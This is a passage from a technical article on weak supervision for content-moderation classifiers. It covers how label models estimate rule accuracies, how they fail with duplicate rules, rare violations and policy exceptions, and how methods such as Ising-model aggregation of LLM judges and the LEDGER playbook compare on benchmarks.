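The tested task closest to content moderation was using ten rules to spot spam in YouTube comments. A classifier trained on labels from the triplet method had an F1 score of 92.3, compared with 91.8 for an earlier label model fitted by gradient descent and 88.3 for majority vote. On finding married couples in news articles, where only 7% of the examples were positive, the scores were 49.6, 44.7 and 19.3, respectively. The triplet method was also 54 times faster than the earlier label model on the spam task and 440 times faster on the news task. But the earlier model took under eight seconds on either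 task, so speed is little reason to choose between them for rule sets of this size.

The gain over majority vote varies. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.81% from estimating accuracies, but they also analyze when majority vote would do just as well. Weighting rules by their estimated accuracy can change which label wins only where rules conflict, so it matters little if the rules seldom overlap or are about equally accurate.

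### Weighing the votes

Now suppose that rules 1 and 2 vote "violating" on a post and rule 3 votes "allowed". Majority vote makes the post violating. With the estimated accuracies, the first vote is four times as likely on a violating post as on an allowed one (0.8 / 0.2). The second contributes a factor of 7/3, and the third, which points the other way, a factor of 1/9:

4 × 7/3 × 1/9 = 1.04

If violating and allowed posts are equally common, the odds are 1.04 to 1, a probability of about 0.51. Parisi and colleagues show that the most probable label is the winner of a weighted vote. For rules like these, each weight is proportional to the logarithm of accuracy / (1 − accuracy), which gives 1.39, 0.85 and 2.20. The weights of the two weaker rules add up to 2.23, so together they narrowly outvote the strong rule at 2.20. Majority vote would have given the classifier a confident "violating"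 label for a post on which the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

### The base rate

Violating posts are usually much rarer than allowed ones. If 5% of posts violate the policy, the odds before any vote are 1 to 19, and the same three votes give a probability of about 0.05 because they nearly cancel out. Even if all three rules voted "violating", the probability would be only 0.82, or 0.46 with a base rate of 1%.

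These low figures are correct for rules that vote on every post. In 1,000 posts with 50 violations, a rule that is right on 80% of violating posts and 80% of allowed posts would flag 40 violating posts and 190 allowed ones.

Most labeling functions for a prohibition abstain on nearly all allowed posts, and they break the simple version of the triplet method. For example, `threat_words` and `threat_score` only ever vote "violating", so they agree on every post where they both vote, however inaccurate the two functions are. The useful evidence is how often they both vote on the same post, compared with how often they would by chance.

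Suppose the base rate is 5%, `threat_words` votes on 30% of violating posts and 1% of allowed ones, and `threat_score` votes on 50% and 2%. In 10,000 posts, `threat_words` would vote on 245 and `threat_score` on 440. Both would vote on about 77 of the same posts, because both rules pick out violating posts. If their votes were unrelated, they would overlap on about 11.

Statisticians measure this excess as a covariance. Parisi and colleagues proved that when two detectors err independently, their covariance is the product of three factors. Two are the detectors' scores, each equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and the third depends only on the base rate. This third factor is 1 when half of the items are violating, 0.19 when 5% are and 0.04 when 1% are, so accuracy has less effect on the covariance as violations become rarer. A team can increase this effect by collecting posts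 that are more likely to violate the policy, but it must then use the base rate of that collection, not of the whole platform.

With three detectors, the same multiplication and division as before gives each one's score, apart from a factor they all share, which is enough to rank them. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that a team also needs the base rate to get each detector's sensitivity and specificity separately.

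A wrong base rate can badly distort these estimates. If the team in this example believed that 10% of posts were violating when the true figure was 5%, Jaffe and colleagues' formulas would put the sensitivity of `threat_words` at 21% instead of 30%, and the share of its votes that are correct at 87% instead of 61%. The label matrix would be the same in both cases, so the team could easily miss the mistake.

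Zhang and colleagues note that two widely used label models, MeTaL and Fu and colleagues' FlyingSquid, require the base rate as an input. Jaffe and colleagues showed how to estimate it from the votes, using how detectors vary together in threes as well as in pairs, but their method requires all three to be independent. Labeling a random sample by hand would usually be simpler. If 50 posts out of 1,000 violated the policy, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The team needs gold labels for testing anyway, so this adds little work, but it means that methods for estimating accuracy without gold labels often still depend on them for the base rate.

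### Why the rules must beat chance

The triplet calculation gives the size of each *a* but not its sign. Rules with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 have *a* values of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.8, and their pairwise products are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32, the same as before. Three mostly wrong rules can therefore agree with one another as often as three mostly correct ones. If each rule is equally accurate on violating and allowed items, more unlabeled data can't distinguish the two cases, because reversing every true label would explain the agreements equally well.

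Choosing between the two solutions requires an assumption. Fu and colleagues calculate both and keep the one in which the rules are better than chance on average. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the detectors are better than chance. Knowing that one particular rule is better than chance would also be enough. Passonneau and Carpenter write that Dawid and Skene's model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many labelers are adversarial.

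A rule can violate the assumption that it does better than chance even when its developer meant it to be accurate. Neeraj's list of bad words was right in only 22% of its votes. That is far worse than a coin toss in a model with a single accuracy for each rule, but it could be well above chance in a model with separate sensitivity and specificity. If 5% of all comments were toxic, for example, a comment containing a listed word would be more than four times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. Rules for rare violations are therefore much more likely to meet the assumption when the label model treats the two kinds of error separately.

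### How much unlabeled data the method needs

In ordinary supervised learning, halving the error takes about four times as many labeled examples. Ratner and colleagues proved in *Data Programming* that their method's error falls at essentially the same rate as unlabeled items are added. A team can therefore keep improving its estimates by running the same rules on more posts, which costs far less than labeling them. The guarantee covers the estimated coverages and accuracies, as well as the classifier the team trains on the probabilistic labels.

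The theorem's rate is more impressive than the number of items it requires. With 2,000 rules, it needs about 313,000 items to guarantee that the typical error in a rule's estimated accuracy is at most 0.1, and about 1.35 million to guarantee 0.05. It also assumes that every accuracy lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so guessing 0.85 for every rule would also keep the error to at most 0.05.

The theorem also requires the votes to follow the model, with independent errors, one accuracy per rule and equal numbers of violating and allowed items. The simplified statement requires at least 2,000 rules. The appendix has a formula for other cases, but for rules with a coverage of at least 30% and accuracies in the assumed range, it still gives a minimum of almost 1,900. The paper's experiments used between 7 and 146 rules, so the theorem doesn't explain their results. Three rules can be enough to recover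 the accuracies, so the large minimum probably comes more from the method of proof than from the problem.

A further condition is that once the votes are known, the classifier's features, which for a safety classifier come from the text of the post, add nothing about the true label. The veiled threat about the house gets no votes, so under this condition its wording would not help identify it as a threat. The condition also means that the classifier could never outperform the label model, which is the main benefit teams hope for, because it would learn nothing beyond the votes.

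Fu and colleagues later proved a similar rate for the triplet method without requiring thousands of rules or assuming that the label model fits the data exactly. Their bound on the trained classifier's error includes a separate term for any mismatch between the label model and the data. Running the rules on more posts reduces the sampling error but not this term.

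## How label models go wrong

The triplet calculation recovered the accuracies of three rules exactly, at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, because the rules erred independently. Suppose a developer replaces the 0.7 rule with a copy of the 0.8 rule, perhaps by pasting the same word list into a new function. The two copies agree on every post, so the average product of their votes is 1. Each copy agrees with the 0.9 rule on 74% of posts, an average product of 0.48. For each copy, the formula now gives

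a² = (1 × 0.48) / 0.48 = 1

which is an accuracy of 1.0. For the 0.9 rule it gives

a² = (0.48 × 0.48) / 1 = 0.23

so *a* is 0.48 and the estimated accuracy is 0.74. The copies disagree with the better rule on 26% of posts, and the better rule is right on 69% of those, but the label model sides with the copies every time. Its labels are right 80% of the time, the same as the copied rule on its own. The original three rules would have given labels that were right 90% of the time.

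More data would not reveal the mistake, because three independent rules with accuracies of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.74 would produce exactly this mix of votes.

Near-copies are more likely in practice and cause similar errors. Suppose two rules with an accuracy of 0.8 share most of a word list and agree on 90% of posts, whereas independent rules of that accuracy would agree on 68%. The label model then estimates an accuracy of 0.95 for each of them and 0.77 for the third rule, whose true accuracy is 0.9. When the overlapping rules both vote "violating" and the third votes "allowed", the label model estimates the probability of a violation at 0.99, but the true probability is 0.36. This split, or its reverse, occurs on 21% of posts.

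Even with the true accuracies, the label model would still count exact copies of a rule as separate evidence. It would multiply the odds by 4 for each of the two copies and divide them by 9 for the other rule, which gives a probability of 0.64. The second copy adds no information, so the odds should be 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31.

### Types of dependency

Two rules are dependent if, among posts with the same true label, one rule's vote helps predict the other's. In *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues named four common types of dependency: similar, fixing, reinforcing and exclusive. A user can declare these to the label model. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) added priority, bolstering and negated.

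| Type | What tends to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | The rules vote alike, whether right or wrong | Two insult lists copied from one source |
| Fixing | The second rule votes only where the first does, disagrees with it and is right | "idiot" and "not an idiot" |
| Reinforcing | The second rule votes only where the first does, agrees with it and is right | "idiot" and "pathetic idiot" |
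| Exclusive | The rules don't vote on the same item | Word lists for English and for Spanish posts |
| Priority | When the rules conflict, the second is right | An old word list and a newer threat model |
| Bolstering | When both rules vote, they agree and are right | "best" and "great" in film reviews |
| Negated | When both rules vote, they conflict and the second is right | "worth" and "not worth" in film reviews |

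Declaring a dependency adds a score and a weight to the label model. The priority score, for example, is +1 if the first rule is wrong and the second right, −1 if the first is right and the second wrong, and 0 otherwise. The label model learns the weight from the label matrix along with the accuracies. A positive weight moves the probabilistic label further toward the second rule's vote than the accuracies alone would. A policy exception closely resembles a priority dependency, except that the policy already sets which clause takes precedence.

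### The cost of modeling dependencies

Rühling Cachay and colleagues found in tests that declaring every known dependency usually made the classifier worse.

They first worked out how far apart the labels from two models can be. One model assumes independence and has a list of accuracy weights, θ. The other has accuracy weights μ₁ and dependency weights μ₂. An accuracy weight is half the log-odds of being right, so an accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to a weight of 0.69. For any row of votes, the two probabilistic labels satisfy

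difference ≤ ½‖μ₁ − θ‖₁ + ¼‖μ₂‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. The labels can therefore differ for two reasons: the accuracy weights differ, or the dependencies are strong.

A second bound covers the classifier. Suppose that the model with dependencies describes the data correctly, with weights μ₁* and μ₂*, but the team uses the independent one. If losses run from 0 to 1, the classifier's expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most

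γ + 2‖μ₁* − θ‖₁ + ‖μ₂*‖₁

where γ is the ordinary error from training on a finite sample. The argument also works in reverse, so inventing dependencies that don't exist can be as harmful as ignoring real ones.

These bounds identify which factors matter but give little indication of how much. With 135 rules, the second bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, once the accuracy weights are off by an average of 0.004. The proof also mistakenly assumes that a dependency's score is nonzero for only one of the two labels. The bound still holds for fixing and reinforcing dependencies, because changing the true label changes their scores by at most 1. But priority, bolstering and negated scores can change from +1 to −1, so for these three types the ¼ should be ½.

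The two experiments are more informative. One used 25,000 film reviews from IMDB and 135 rules, each matching one word or a pair of words. The other used 12,294 short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset and 85 rules for telling professors from teachers. The researchers chose rules with plausible dependencies, such as "worth" and "not worth". They then used the true labels to rank the dependencies by strength of evidence, which a team without true labels could not do. They declared the top-ranked dependencies of each type, starting with one per type and going up to 40, and trained a small neural network on the resulting labels.

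They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On the film reviews, declaring the top one or three dependencies of each type raised ROC-AUC by less than half a percentage point. Declaring more than a handful lowered it by up to 4 points on one dataset and 8 on the other, compared with ignoring dependencies. Using an algorithm to find dependencies also did worse than ignoring them.

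The cause is unclear. The researchers suspect that the rules were already nearly independent and that a more complex model needs more data. They advise modeling at most a few dependencies. The result suggests that a team that finds a duplicate should remove it instead of adjusting the label model to account for it. It doesn't show that duplicates are harmless, since none of the hand-picked dependencies were of the similar or exclusive type.

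### When independence gives confident mistakes

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It combines the votes of LLM judges, each of which labels every item. The judges often share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. An Ising model has a parameter for each judge's tendency to vote "violating" and a coupling parameter for each pair of judges. When the coupling is positive, the two judges vote "violating" together more often than their separate tendencies would produce.

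If the couplings between judges are the same for violating and allowed items, the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant judges. If the couplings differ, the best decision also depends on which pairs of judges voted together.

A label model that assumes judges' errors are independent can fail even when it has each judge's correct error rates. For example, suppose judges 1 and 3 nearly always vote alike, and judge 2 usually votes differently from both. On one item, judge 1 votes "allowed" and the other two vote "violating". The model puts the probability of a violation at 0.968, but the true probability is 0.038. Judges 1 and 3 very rarely split on a violating item, but the model can't represent their tendency to agree.

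This example is unusual because judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong, and the pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, the independent model would be right on 84% of items, only slightly below the correct model's 86%. The near-copies described earlier do more damage when the rules are ordinary and mostly accurate.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges doesn't necessarily help. In their first theorem, every judge votes "violating" half the time, whatever the true label, so no single judge's vote is informative. But most judges vote the same way on violating items, whether that vote is "violating" or "allowed", while their votes split more evenly on allowed items. A method that assumes the judges are independent always chooses the more common label, while one that measures how lopsided the vote is makes almost no errors once there are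 enough judges.

In the second theorem, every judge is better than chance, but most judges wrongly vote "allowed" on some fixed share of violating items. If that share is 30%, a weighted vote misses 30% of violations however many judges the team adds. The better method catches them by treating a very lopsided vote as a sign of a violation, even when the judges vote "allowed". That rule would be strange for content moderation, because most posts are harmless and nearly every judge will vote to allow them. The theorems prove that such failures are possible but don't show that they are common.

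The toxicity experiment is better evidence. It used online comments and six LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The correct label was "toxic" if at least half of the human annotators had marked the comment as toxic. Using up to 3,000 comments without their labels to fit each method, the researchers got these accuracies on test comments:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ising model, couplings differ by label | 79% |
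| Ising model, same couplings | 77% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 72% |
| Majority vote | 69% |

On two other tasks, the gains over the weighted vote were 8 points for judging relevance and 7 for judging summaries. Modeling dependence gained 7 points on toxicity here but lost up to 8 with the keyword rules, most likely because of the number of voters. With six judges, the fuller Ising model has 43 unknowns, and the frequencies of the 64 possible vote patterns give 63 independent figures to estimate them from. The 135 film-review rules form 9,045 pairs, and most of those rules abstain on most reviews. Modeling dependence therefore makes more sense for a few LLM judges than for a long list of narrow rules.

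### Rules that vote only one way

One-way rules break the simple triplet method because whether two of them agree depends on which way they vote, not on how accurate they are. The average product of their votes is positive for two rules on the same side and negative for two on opposite sides. But two independent rules that are both better than chance must have a positive average product, so the method has to rate one side as worse than chance. It then counts every vote from that side as evidence for the opposite label. With many rules for prohibitions and few for permitted content, the permissive rules would probably be the ones rated worse than chance.

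The usual fix is to give each rule two error rates and treat an abstention as weak evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues give the formula for when voters err independently. By the earlier figures, `threat_words` votes on 30% of violating posts and 1% of allowed ones, so a vote multiplies the odds of a violation by 30, and an abstention multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71.

The fix brings back the independence problem in another form. Suppose ten such rules all abstain on the veiled threat "Lovely house. Shame if it burned down." If 5% of posts violate the policy, the label model treats the ten abstentions as independent and lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to 0.16%. But the rules all abstain because they look for explicit wording, so their abstentions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A model that ignored abstentions would have left the label uncertain,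 whereas this one confidently labels the threat as allowed and so trains the classifier to allow veiled threats.

### Rare violations

Duplicate rules do more harm when violations are rare. With the same `threat_words` figures, adding an exact copy of the rule counts its vote twice. If half of all posts are violating, this raises the probability of a violation from 0.97 to 0.999, which hardly matters. If 1% are violating, it raises the probability from 0.23 to 0.90, so a post that is probably allowed becomes a confident example of a violation.

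Tests on balanced data can't show how well modeling dependence between labeling functions works when violations are rare. The toxicity experiment drew equal numbers of comments from four bands of toxicity, so about half were toxic and many were borderline. On a platform where 1% of posts violate policy, the benefits of modeling dependence and the penalties for getting it wrong could both be very different.

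### Accuracy that varies with the content

Label models usually assign each rule a single accuracy for all content. Suppose three rules are each right on 95% of comments under news articles but on only 55% of posts in a gaming forum, where friends insult one another for fun. If half of the posts come from each place, each rule is right 75% of the time overall.

The rules err independently within each place but not in the combined collection, because most of the errors come from the forum. The average product of two rules' votes is 0.41 instead of the expected 0.25, so the triplet method estimates an accuracy of 0.82 for each rule. When all three vote "violating" on a forum post, the label model gives a probability of 0.99, but the true probability is 0.65. Fitting a separate label model for each place would solve the problem, provided that the team knows how to separate the posts by place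 and has enough posts from each.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested label models on restaurant reviews and YouTube comments in *WRENCH*, a benchmark for weak supervision. They used the true labels to generate three sets of rules: the most accurate, the most strongly correlated, and those whose accuracy varied most between clusters of similar texts. All the label models performed about equally well with the most accurate rules. With the other two sets, their performance differed widely, and newer label models did better than older ones.

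The ranking also changed between datasets. With correlated rules, Dawid and Skene's method did much better relative to majority vote on the restaurant reviews than on the YouTube comments. So a team can't assume that the label model that worked best on someone else's rules will work best on its own rules.

### Do label models beat majority vote?

Label models can go wrong in so many ways that estimating accuracies may not be worth the trouble. WRENCH compares six ways of combining votes on 14 classification datasets, using rules that people wrote for each dataset. The table below gives average scores out of 100, mixing accuracy and F1. The first column shows scores for the combined votes themselves. The other columns show scores for classifiers trained on the resulting probabilistic labels, and the last column covers only the ten text datasets.

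| Method | Votes alone | Logistic regression | Small neural network | BERT language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| Weighted majority vote | 53.4 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| MeTaL | 58.4 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Data programming | 55.5 | 61.9 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| Dawid and Skene | 53.4 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| FlyingSquid (triplets) | 45.0 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 51.1 |

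MeTaL has a small lead before training, but after training, majority vote has the best average with every kind of classifier, even though MeTaL and data programming had the advantage of settings tuned on labeled validation data. This result fits poorly with the theory behind label models, especially the triplet method, which comes last in every column.

However, the averages don't show how much the results varied between datasets. No method did best on every dataset, and FlyingSquid was part of the best combination on four of them. On the IMDB reviews, the choice of label model made almost no difference: data programming, MeTaL, FlyingSquid and Dawid and Skene's method all scored between 70.4 and 71.0. On finding married couples in news articles, a task with few positives, the same four methods ranged from 15.5 to 46.6. The two tasks use different measures, so their scores aren't directly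 comparable, but the second range is wide enough to show that the choice of label model can matter a great deal.

In detecting spam in YouTube comments, the benchmark's closest task to moderation, the three best combinations all used majority vote and scored between 97.6% and 98.0%, slightly above the best classifier trained on gold labels. When Fu and colleagues introduced the triplet method, they reported that it beat majority vote by 4 points on a version of this task that also had ten rules. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different classifiers and, as Zhang and colleagues warn, datasets with the same name often come with different rules. A label model's advantage of a few points may therefore disappear when the rules or classifier change.

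Majority vote probably does well because it doesn't have to estimate weights for the rules. A duplicated rule still counts twice, but the agreement between the two copies doesn't increase the weight of either. With many overlapping rules, avoiding that increase may matter more than the benefit of good weights. But majority vote still can't settle a conflict with one rule on each side, such as `insult_words` against `official_work`, so the team has to find another way to set the relative weight of those rules.

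### Using a few gold labels

The most direct remedy is to check the rules against gold labels. Rühling Cachay and colleagues recommend a small labeled set for comparing label models. The same set can also be used to estimate the accuracy of individual rules, but a random sample is inefficient for this. In the earlier example, `threat_words` votes on about 2.5% of posts, so 500 random gold labels would include only about 12 of its votes. The margin of error on its accuracy would be almost 30 percentage points.

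Labeling posts where the rules conflict takes much less work. In the example with the copied rule, the team could label 100 posts where the copies disagree with the 0.9 rule. It would expect the 0.9 rule to be right on about 69 of them, give or take 9, which is enough to show that the label model has the ranking backwards. The team should also label some posts where the rules agree, because rules that make the same mistake don't conflict.

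With 500 labels, a team can measure an accuracy near 80% to within about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious failure, but choosing between label models takes more labels, because a gap like the one between majority vote and MeTaL in the benchmark is too small to detect with 500.

### Confidence intervals for probabilistic labels

Gold labels can also show when a probabilistic label is too confident. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) does this without assuming that the rules are independent. Its method estimates each rule's error rate from a small labeled sample, with a margin for sampling error. It then considers every assignment of label probabilities consistent with the rules' votes and those error rates. For any group of posts, the lowest and highest shares of violations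 among these assignments are the ends of the confidence interval.

The copied-rule example can be worked out by hand. Suppose the team knows that the copies are wrong on 20% of posts and the other rule is wrong on 10%. They disagree on 26% of posts, and exactly one side is wrong each time. The copies must therefore be wrong on 18% of all posts while the other rule is right, and right on 8% while it is wrong. On 13% of posts, the copies vote "violating" and the other rule votes "allowed". The 8% where only the copies are right may fall entirely inside this group or entirely outside it, so between 0% and 62% of the group is violating. The interval is wide, but it excludes the label model's answer of 100%.

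When the error rates are estimated from 100 gold labels, with a margin of one standard error, the interval grows to 0–88%. At the usual 95% confidence level, it covers the whole range from 0% to 100%. Narrowing it to 0–88% at that level would take about 400 gold labels.

Álvarez and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with 100 gold labels each. Whenever they plotted intervals based on one standard error, those intervals contained the true shares. The intervals are valid for all groups at once, so they remain valid when a team searches for the worst groups. If the interval for posts with probabilistic labels above 0.9 is 50% to 70%, for instance, the team knows not to treat those labels as correct.

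The method also produces its own probabilistic labels. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was lower than Snorkel's on six of the eight datasets. Part of that advantage probably comes from the 100 gold labels, which Snorkel didn't use. Calibration was still poor on some tasks. On text-message spam, the error was 0.30 for the new method, 0.32 for majority vote and 0.34 for Snorkel, so none of the three produced reliable probabilities.

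The main limitation is that the intervals describe groups of posts. They are loose when a group is small or there are few rules, so they provide little information about whether a particular post violates the policy.

### Removing duplicate rules

It is usually better to remove duplicate rules before fitting the label model. When two rules are near-copies, merging them into one that votes whenever either would have is often safer, because deleting one can lose the few votes that only it casts.

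Near-copies can be identified by the mistakes they share, which takes gold labels to confirm. Frequent agreement is not enough, because two independent rules that are each right 97% of the time will agree on 94% of posts, more than the near-copies did.

A team can spot signs of this problem without gold labels by comparing accuracy estimates from different triplets. Suppose the team adds an independent 0.7 rule to the two copies and the 0.9 rule. Each copy then belongs to three triplets. The two that contain the other copy put its accuracy at 1.0, and the third puts it at 0.8. The median is 1.0, which hides the problem, so the team should also look at the individual estimates. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest a similar check for correlations between voters that remain after allowing for uncertainty about the true label.

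Because labeling functions are programs, developers can also read them to find rules that are likely to share mistakes, which nobody can do with two LLM judges. Two rules that load the same word list or call the same threat model are obvious candidates for merging, and Rühling Cachay and colleagues cite earlier work that finds such links by analyzing the code automatically. But reading the code won't reveal every shared error. If a developer who has never seen a veiled threat writes ten rules, they may all miss the same posts even if they share no code.

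## Exceptions, precedence and gaps: conflicts that are not noise

Two rules in a content policy can conflict because at least one of them mislabels the post, because both of their clauses apply and one overrides the other, or because the policy doesn't settle the case. A label model treats every conflict as the first kind, a measurement error, because it assumes that each post has one true label. This is reasonable for rules about genes and diseases.

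### Three posts

In each of these posts, a rule for a prohibition conflicts with a rule for permitted content:

- "Dana, you idiot, Senator Ruiz's budget speech is tonight." `insult_words` votes "violating". `official_work` votes "allowed" because the post names a senator and mentions the budget, but nobody is criticizing Ruiz. This conflict is noise, because one rule misfired.
- "He wrote 'you pathetic idiot' to me," on the board for reporting users. `insult_words` found an insult and `report_board` found a report, and both are really there. H3 is an exception to H1, so the post is allowed. This conflict is a matter of precedence.
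- "Ruiz, you idiot, your budget ruined us," a month after Ruiz left the Senate. If the list of office-holders still includes Ruiz, the votes conflict. H5 counts national office-holders as public figures but doesn't mention former ones, so this conflict comes from a gap in the policy.

The first and third posts get the same votes, which are the label model's only input, so its output is the same for both. With the accuracies used earlier, 0.6 for `insult_words` and 0.9 for `official_work`, each post gets a 0.14 probability of violating. The first post is a violation, and the third has no correct label until someone amends H5.

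Precedence also distorts the accuracy estimates. Suppose `insult_words` votes correctly on 90% of the ordinary posts it labels but, because of the exception, is wrong on every report it labels. Its overall accuracy is 81% if reports make up a tenth of its votes and 45% if they make up half. The score for an ordinary insult that no other rule votes on would then drop from 0.81 to 0.45, although neither the rule nor the policy has changed.

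A developer can sort many conflicts just by looking at the clause numbers attached to the rules. The harassment policy has two prohibitions and two permissions, which makes four pairs:

| Clauses | How they relate | What a conflict means |
|---|---|---|
| H1 (insults) and H3 (reporting abuse) | Both can apply, and H3 is the exception | H3 wins |
| H1 (insults) and H4 (criticism of public figures) | They can't both apply to the same target | A rule misfired, or H5 leaves the target's status open |
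| H2 (threats) and H3 (reporting abuse) | "Abuse" may or may not include threats | The policy team has to decide |
| H2 (threats) and H4 (criticism of public figures) | A threat isn't criticism | H2 wins |

A person makes each of these four decisions once, whereas a label model would estimate the answers from thousands of votes. In a long policy, most pairs of clauses will never apply to the same content, so the team can start with the pairs that conflict most often.

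Real policies contain other relations too. Lu and colleagues labeled 92 relations among their 93 atomic rules and found four types. Besides overriding another rule, a rule can set a condition that must be met before another applies (as when a policy prohibits violent images only if the user posts them to celebrate the violence), shift a threshold (for instance, from removal to a warning label), or be independent. The best of the ten models they tested on identifying these relations averaged an F1 of 64.8 across the four types, compared with 86.7 for human experts. LLaVAGuard, the safety model that was best at spotting prohibited content, scored zero on overrides. A team that asks an LLM which clause takes precedence should therefore check the answers.

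### Three ways to encode an exception

The post that quotes an insult to report it is a good test of how to encode an exception. To keep the arithmetic short, let `reports_abuse` be a merged rule that votes "allowed" whenever `report_board` or `quotes_abuse` would, with an accuracy of 0.8. If the label model treats `reports_abuse` and `insult_words` as unrelated voters, it gives the post a 0.27 probability of violating the policy. The alternatives give the following results.

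| Encoding | Probability of violating |
|---|---|
| Condition inside `insult_words`, with no separate exception rule | 0.50 (no votes) |
| Condition inside `insult_words`, keeping `reports_abuse` as a voter | 0.20 |
| "Fixing" dependency with a learned weight of 1 | 0.12 |
| "Fixing" dependency with a learned weight of 2 | 0.05 |
| Ordered list that checks exceptions first | 0 |

The simplest encoding adds a condition to the prohibiting rule, so that `insult_words` abstains if the post is a report. On its own, this leaves the post without a label, so the classifier's training data has no examples of the exception. Keeping `reports_abuse` as a voter supplies the label, but the two rules then never vote on the same post, so the label model can no longer compare them. The developer also has to add the condition to every rule that detects insults, and any rule they miss will still conflict with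 `reports_abuse`. This encoding suits gates better than exceptions, because a gate is part of the prohibition.

A second option is to declare a "fixing" dependency between the two rules. Ratner and colleagues define this dependency's score as 1 when the prohibition rule is wrong and the exception rule is right. But the label model learns the weight on that score from the votes, and the weight may be small or even negative. Declaring the dependency therefore can't guarantee that the label model treats an exception as absolute, even if the policy does. The pair also fits the "fixing" type poorly, because `reports_abuse` votes on every post on the reporting board, whether or not the post contains an insult.

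Declaring dependencies between rules has had mixed results. Ratner and colleagues gained 2.3 points of F1 in a disease-tagging task by letting developers declare them, but declaring more than a handful lowered performance in the film-review experiment. Ten insult rules and three exception rules would already need 30 declared dependencies. Rühling Cachay and colleagues also point out that newer label models, including the triplet method, support only correlations between pairs of rules, so developers who use them can't declare a "fixing" dependency.

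An ordered list applies the first matching rule from the top. With exceptions at the top, the report is allowed, and the reason is easy to see. But later rules can't correct a mistake near the top. The post insulting Dana matches `official_work` first and is allowed, no matter how many insult rules would have voted against it.

Putting all the exceptions at the top also misreads the policy. It would allow "Senator Ruiz, I will find you and hurt you over this budget" because `official_work` comes before the threat rules. An exception should be checked only before the prohibition it belongs to. The label model does little better, giving the threat a probability of 0.31 if only `threat_words` and `official_work` vote.

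No encoding can fix a poor detector. An insult to a moderator on the reporting board, such as "you pathetic idiot, answer my report", gets the same votes as a genuine report, so every method in the table gives both the same label.

### LEDGER: learning exceptions and checking them first

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested an ordered list that works section by section. Their system, LEDGER, leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a "playbook" of about ten short rules. An LLM applies the rules, which are sentences in its prompt rather than code.

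Each section of the policy has two tiers. The model first checks the exceptions, which send a post to "normal" or to a less serious category, and then the rules for violations. If nothing in the first section applies, it moves to the next, and finally falls back on the policy text. Every rule also lists cases where it doesn't apply. For example, one exception treats reclaimed slurs and speech condemning bigotry as normal, unless the post expresses hostility toward a group.

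A stronger LLM writes the playbook from 240 to 480 labeled examples, with another 100 to 200 for choosing between versions. It is shown the examples that were misclassified using the policy alone and a sample of those classified correctly, because a rule written to fix one mistake can easily break other decisions. The model that applies the playbook must cite the rule behind each decision, so LEDGER can count how many errors each rule fixed and how many it caused. LEDGER locks a rule if at least 80% of the decisions citing it are right, at least 80% of the decisions it changed are improvements, and it doesn't increase false positives for protected groups. LEDGER deletes rules that are never cited or do net harm, and rewrites the rest.

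These are five of the ten rules for HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The counts are for the 480 training examples.

| Rule (paraphrased) | Errors fixed | Errors caused | Right when cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception: swearing for emphasis is normal | 19 | 3 | 89% |
| Exception: harsh grievances about a group are only offensive | 16 | 8 | 48% |
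| Exception: reclaimed terms and counter-speech are normal | 15 | 10 | 72% |
| Violation: malicious use of severe slurs is hate speech | 3 | 2 | 82% |
| Violation: dehumanizing a group is hate speech | 0 | 0 | 73% |

LEDGER locked only the first. Across all ten rules, the six exceptions account for 75 of the 80 fixes and 34 of the 37 new errors. The policy text was already good enough for identifying hate speech, but it lacked a clear account of what isn't hate speech.

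The official policy defines hate speech as content that "attacks, demeans, dehumanizes, degrades" people for a protected trait. The second rule in the table, a learned exception, moves some stereotyping of groups down to "offensive", which looks more like amending the policy than interpreting it. The exception came from the annotators' labels, and nobody responsible for the policy approved it. Rules like this are a reason to follow Badhe and Tiwari's recommendation that experts review playbooks before anyone uses them.

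The tests compare the policy alone with the policy plus the playbook. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. Social Bias Frames contains posts with implied stereotypes, and Unfair-ToS contains clauses from online terms of service, labeled under an EU consumer directive.

| Dataset (test items) | Macro-F1 | Errors fixed / caused | Subgroup false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (500) | 58.9 → 68.4 | 79 / 37 | 40.9% → 16.8% |
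| Social Bias Frames (350) | 69.5 → 73.7 | 49 / 25 | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Unfair-ToS (350) | 74.9 → 86.0 | 46 / 9 | 19.1% → 9.8% |

For the two sets of posts, the last column is the share of non-hateful posts about protected groups that the model classified as hate speech. For the contracts, the "subgroups" are topics such as liability. The main result, a fall of up to 24.1 percentage points, comes from HateXplain. On Social Bias Frames the rate more than doubled, but only from 2 to 5 of 27 posts. A stricter version, meant to allow no increase, still reached 14.8% and lost the gain in Macro-F1.

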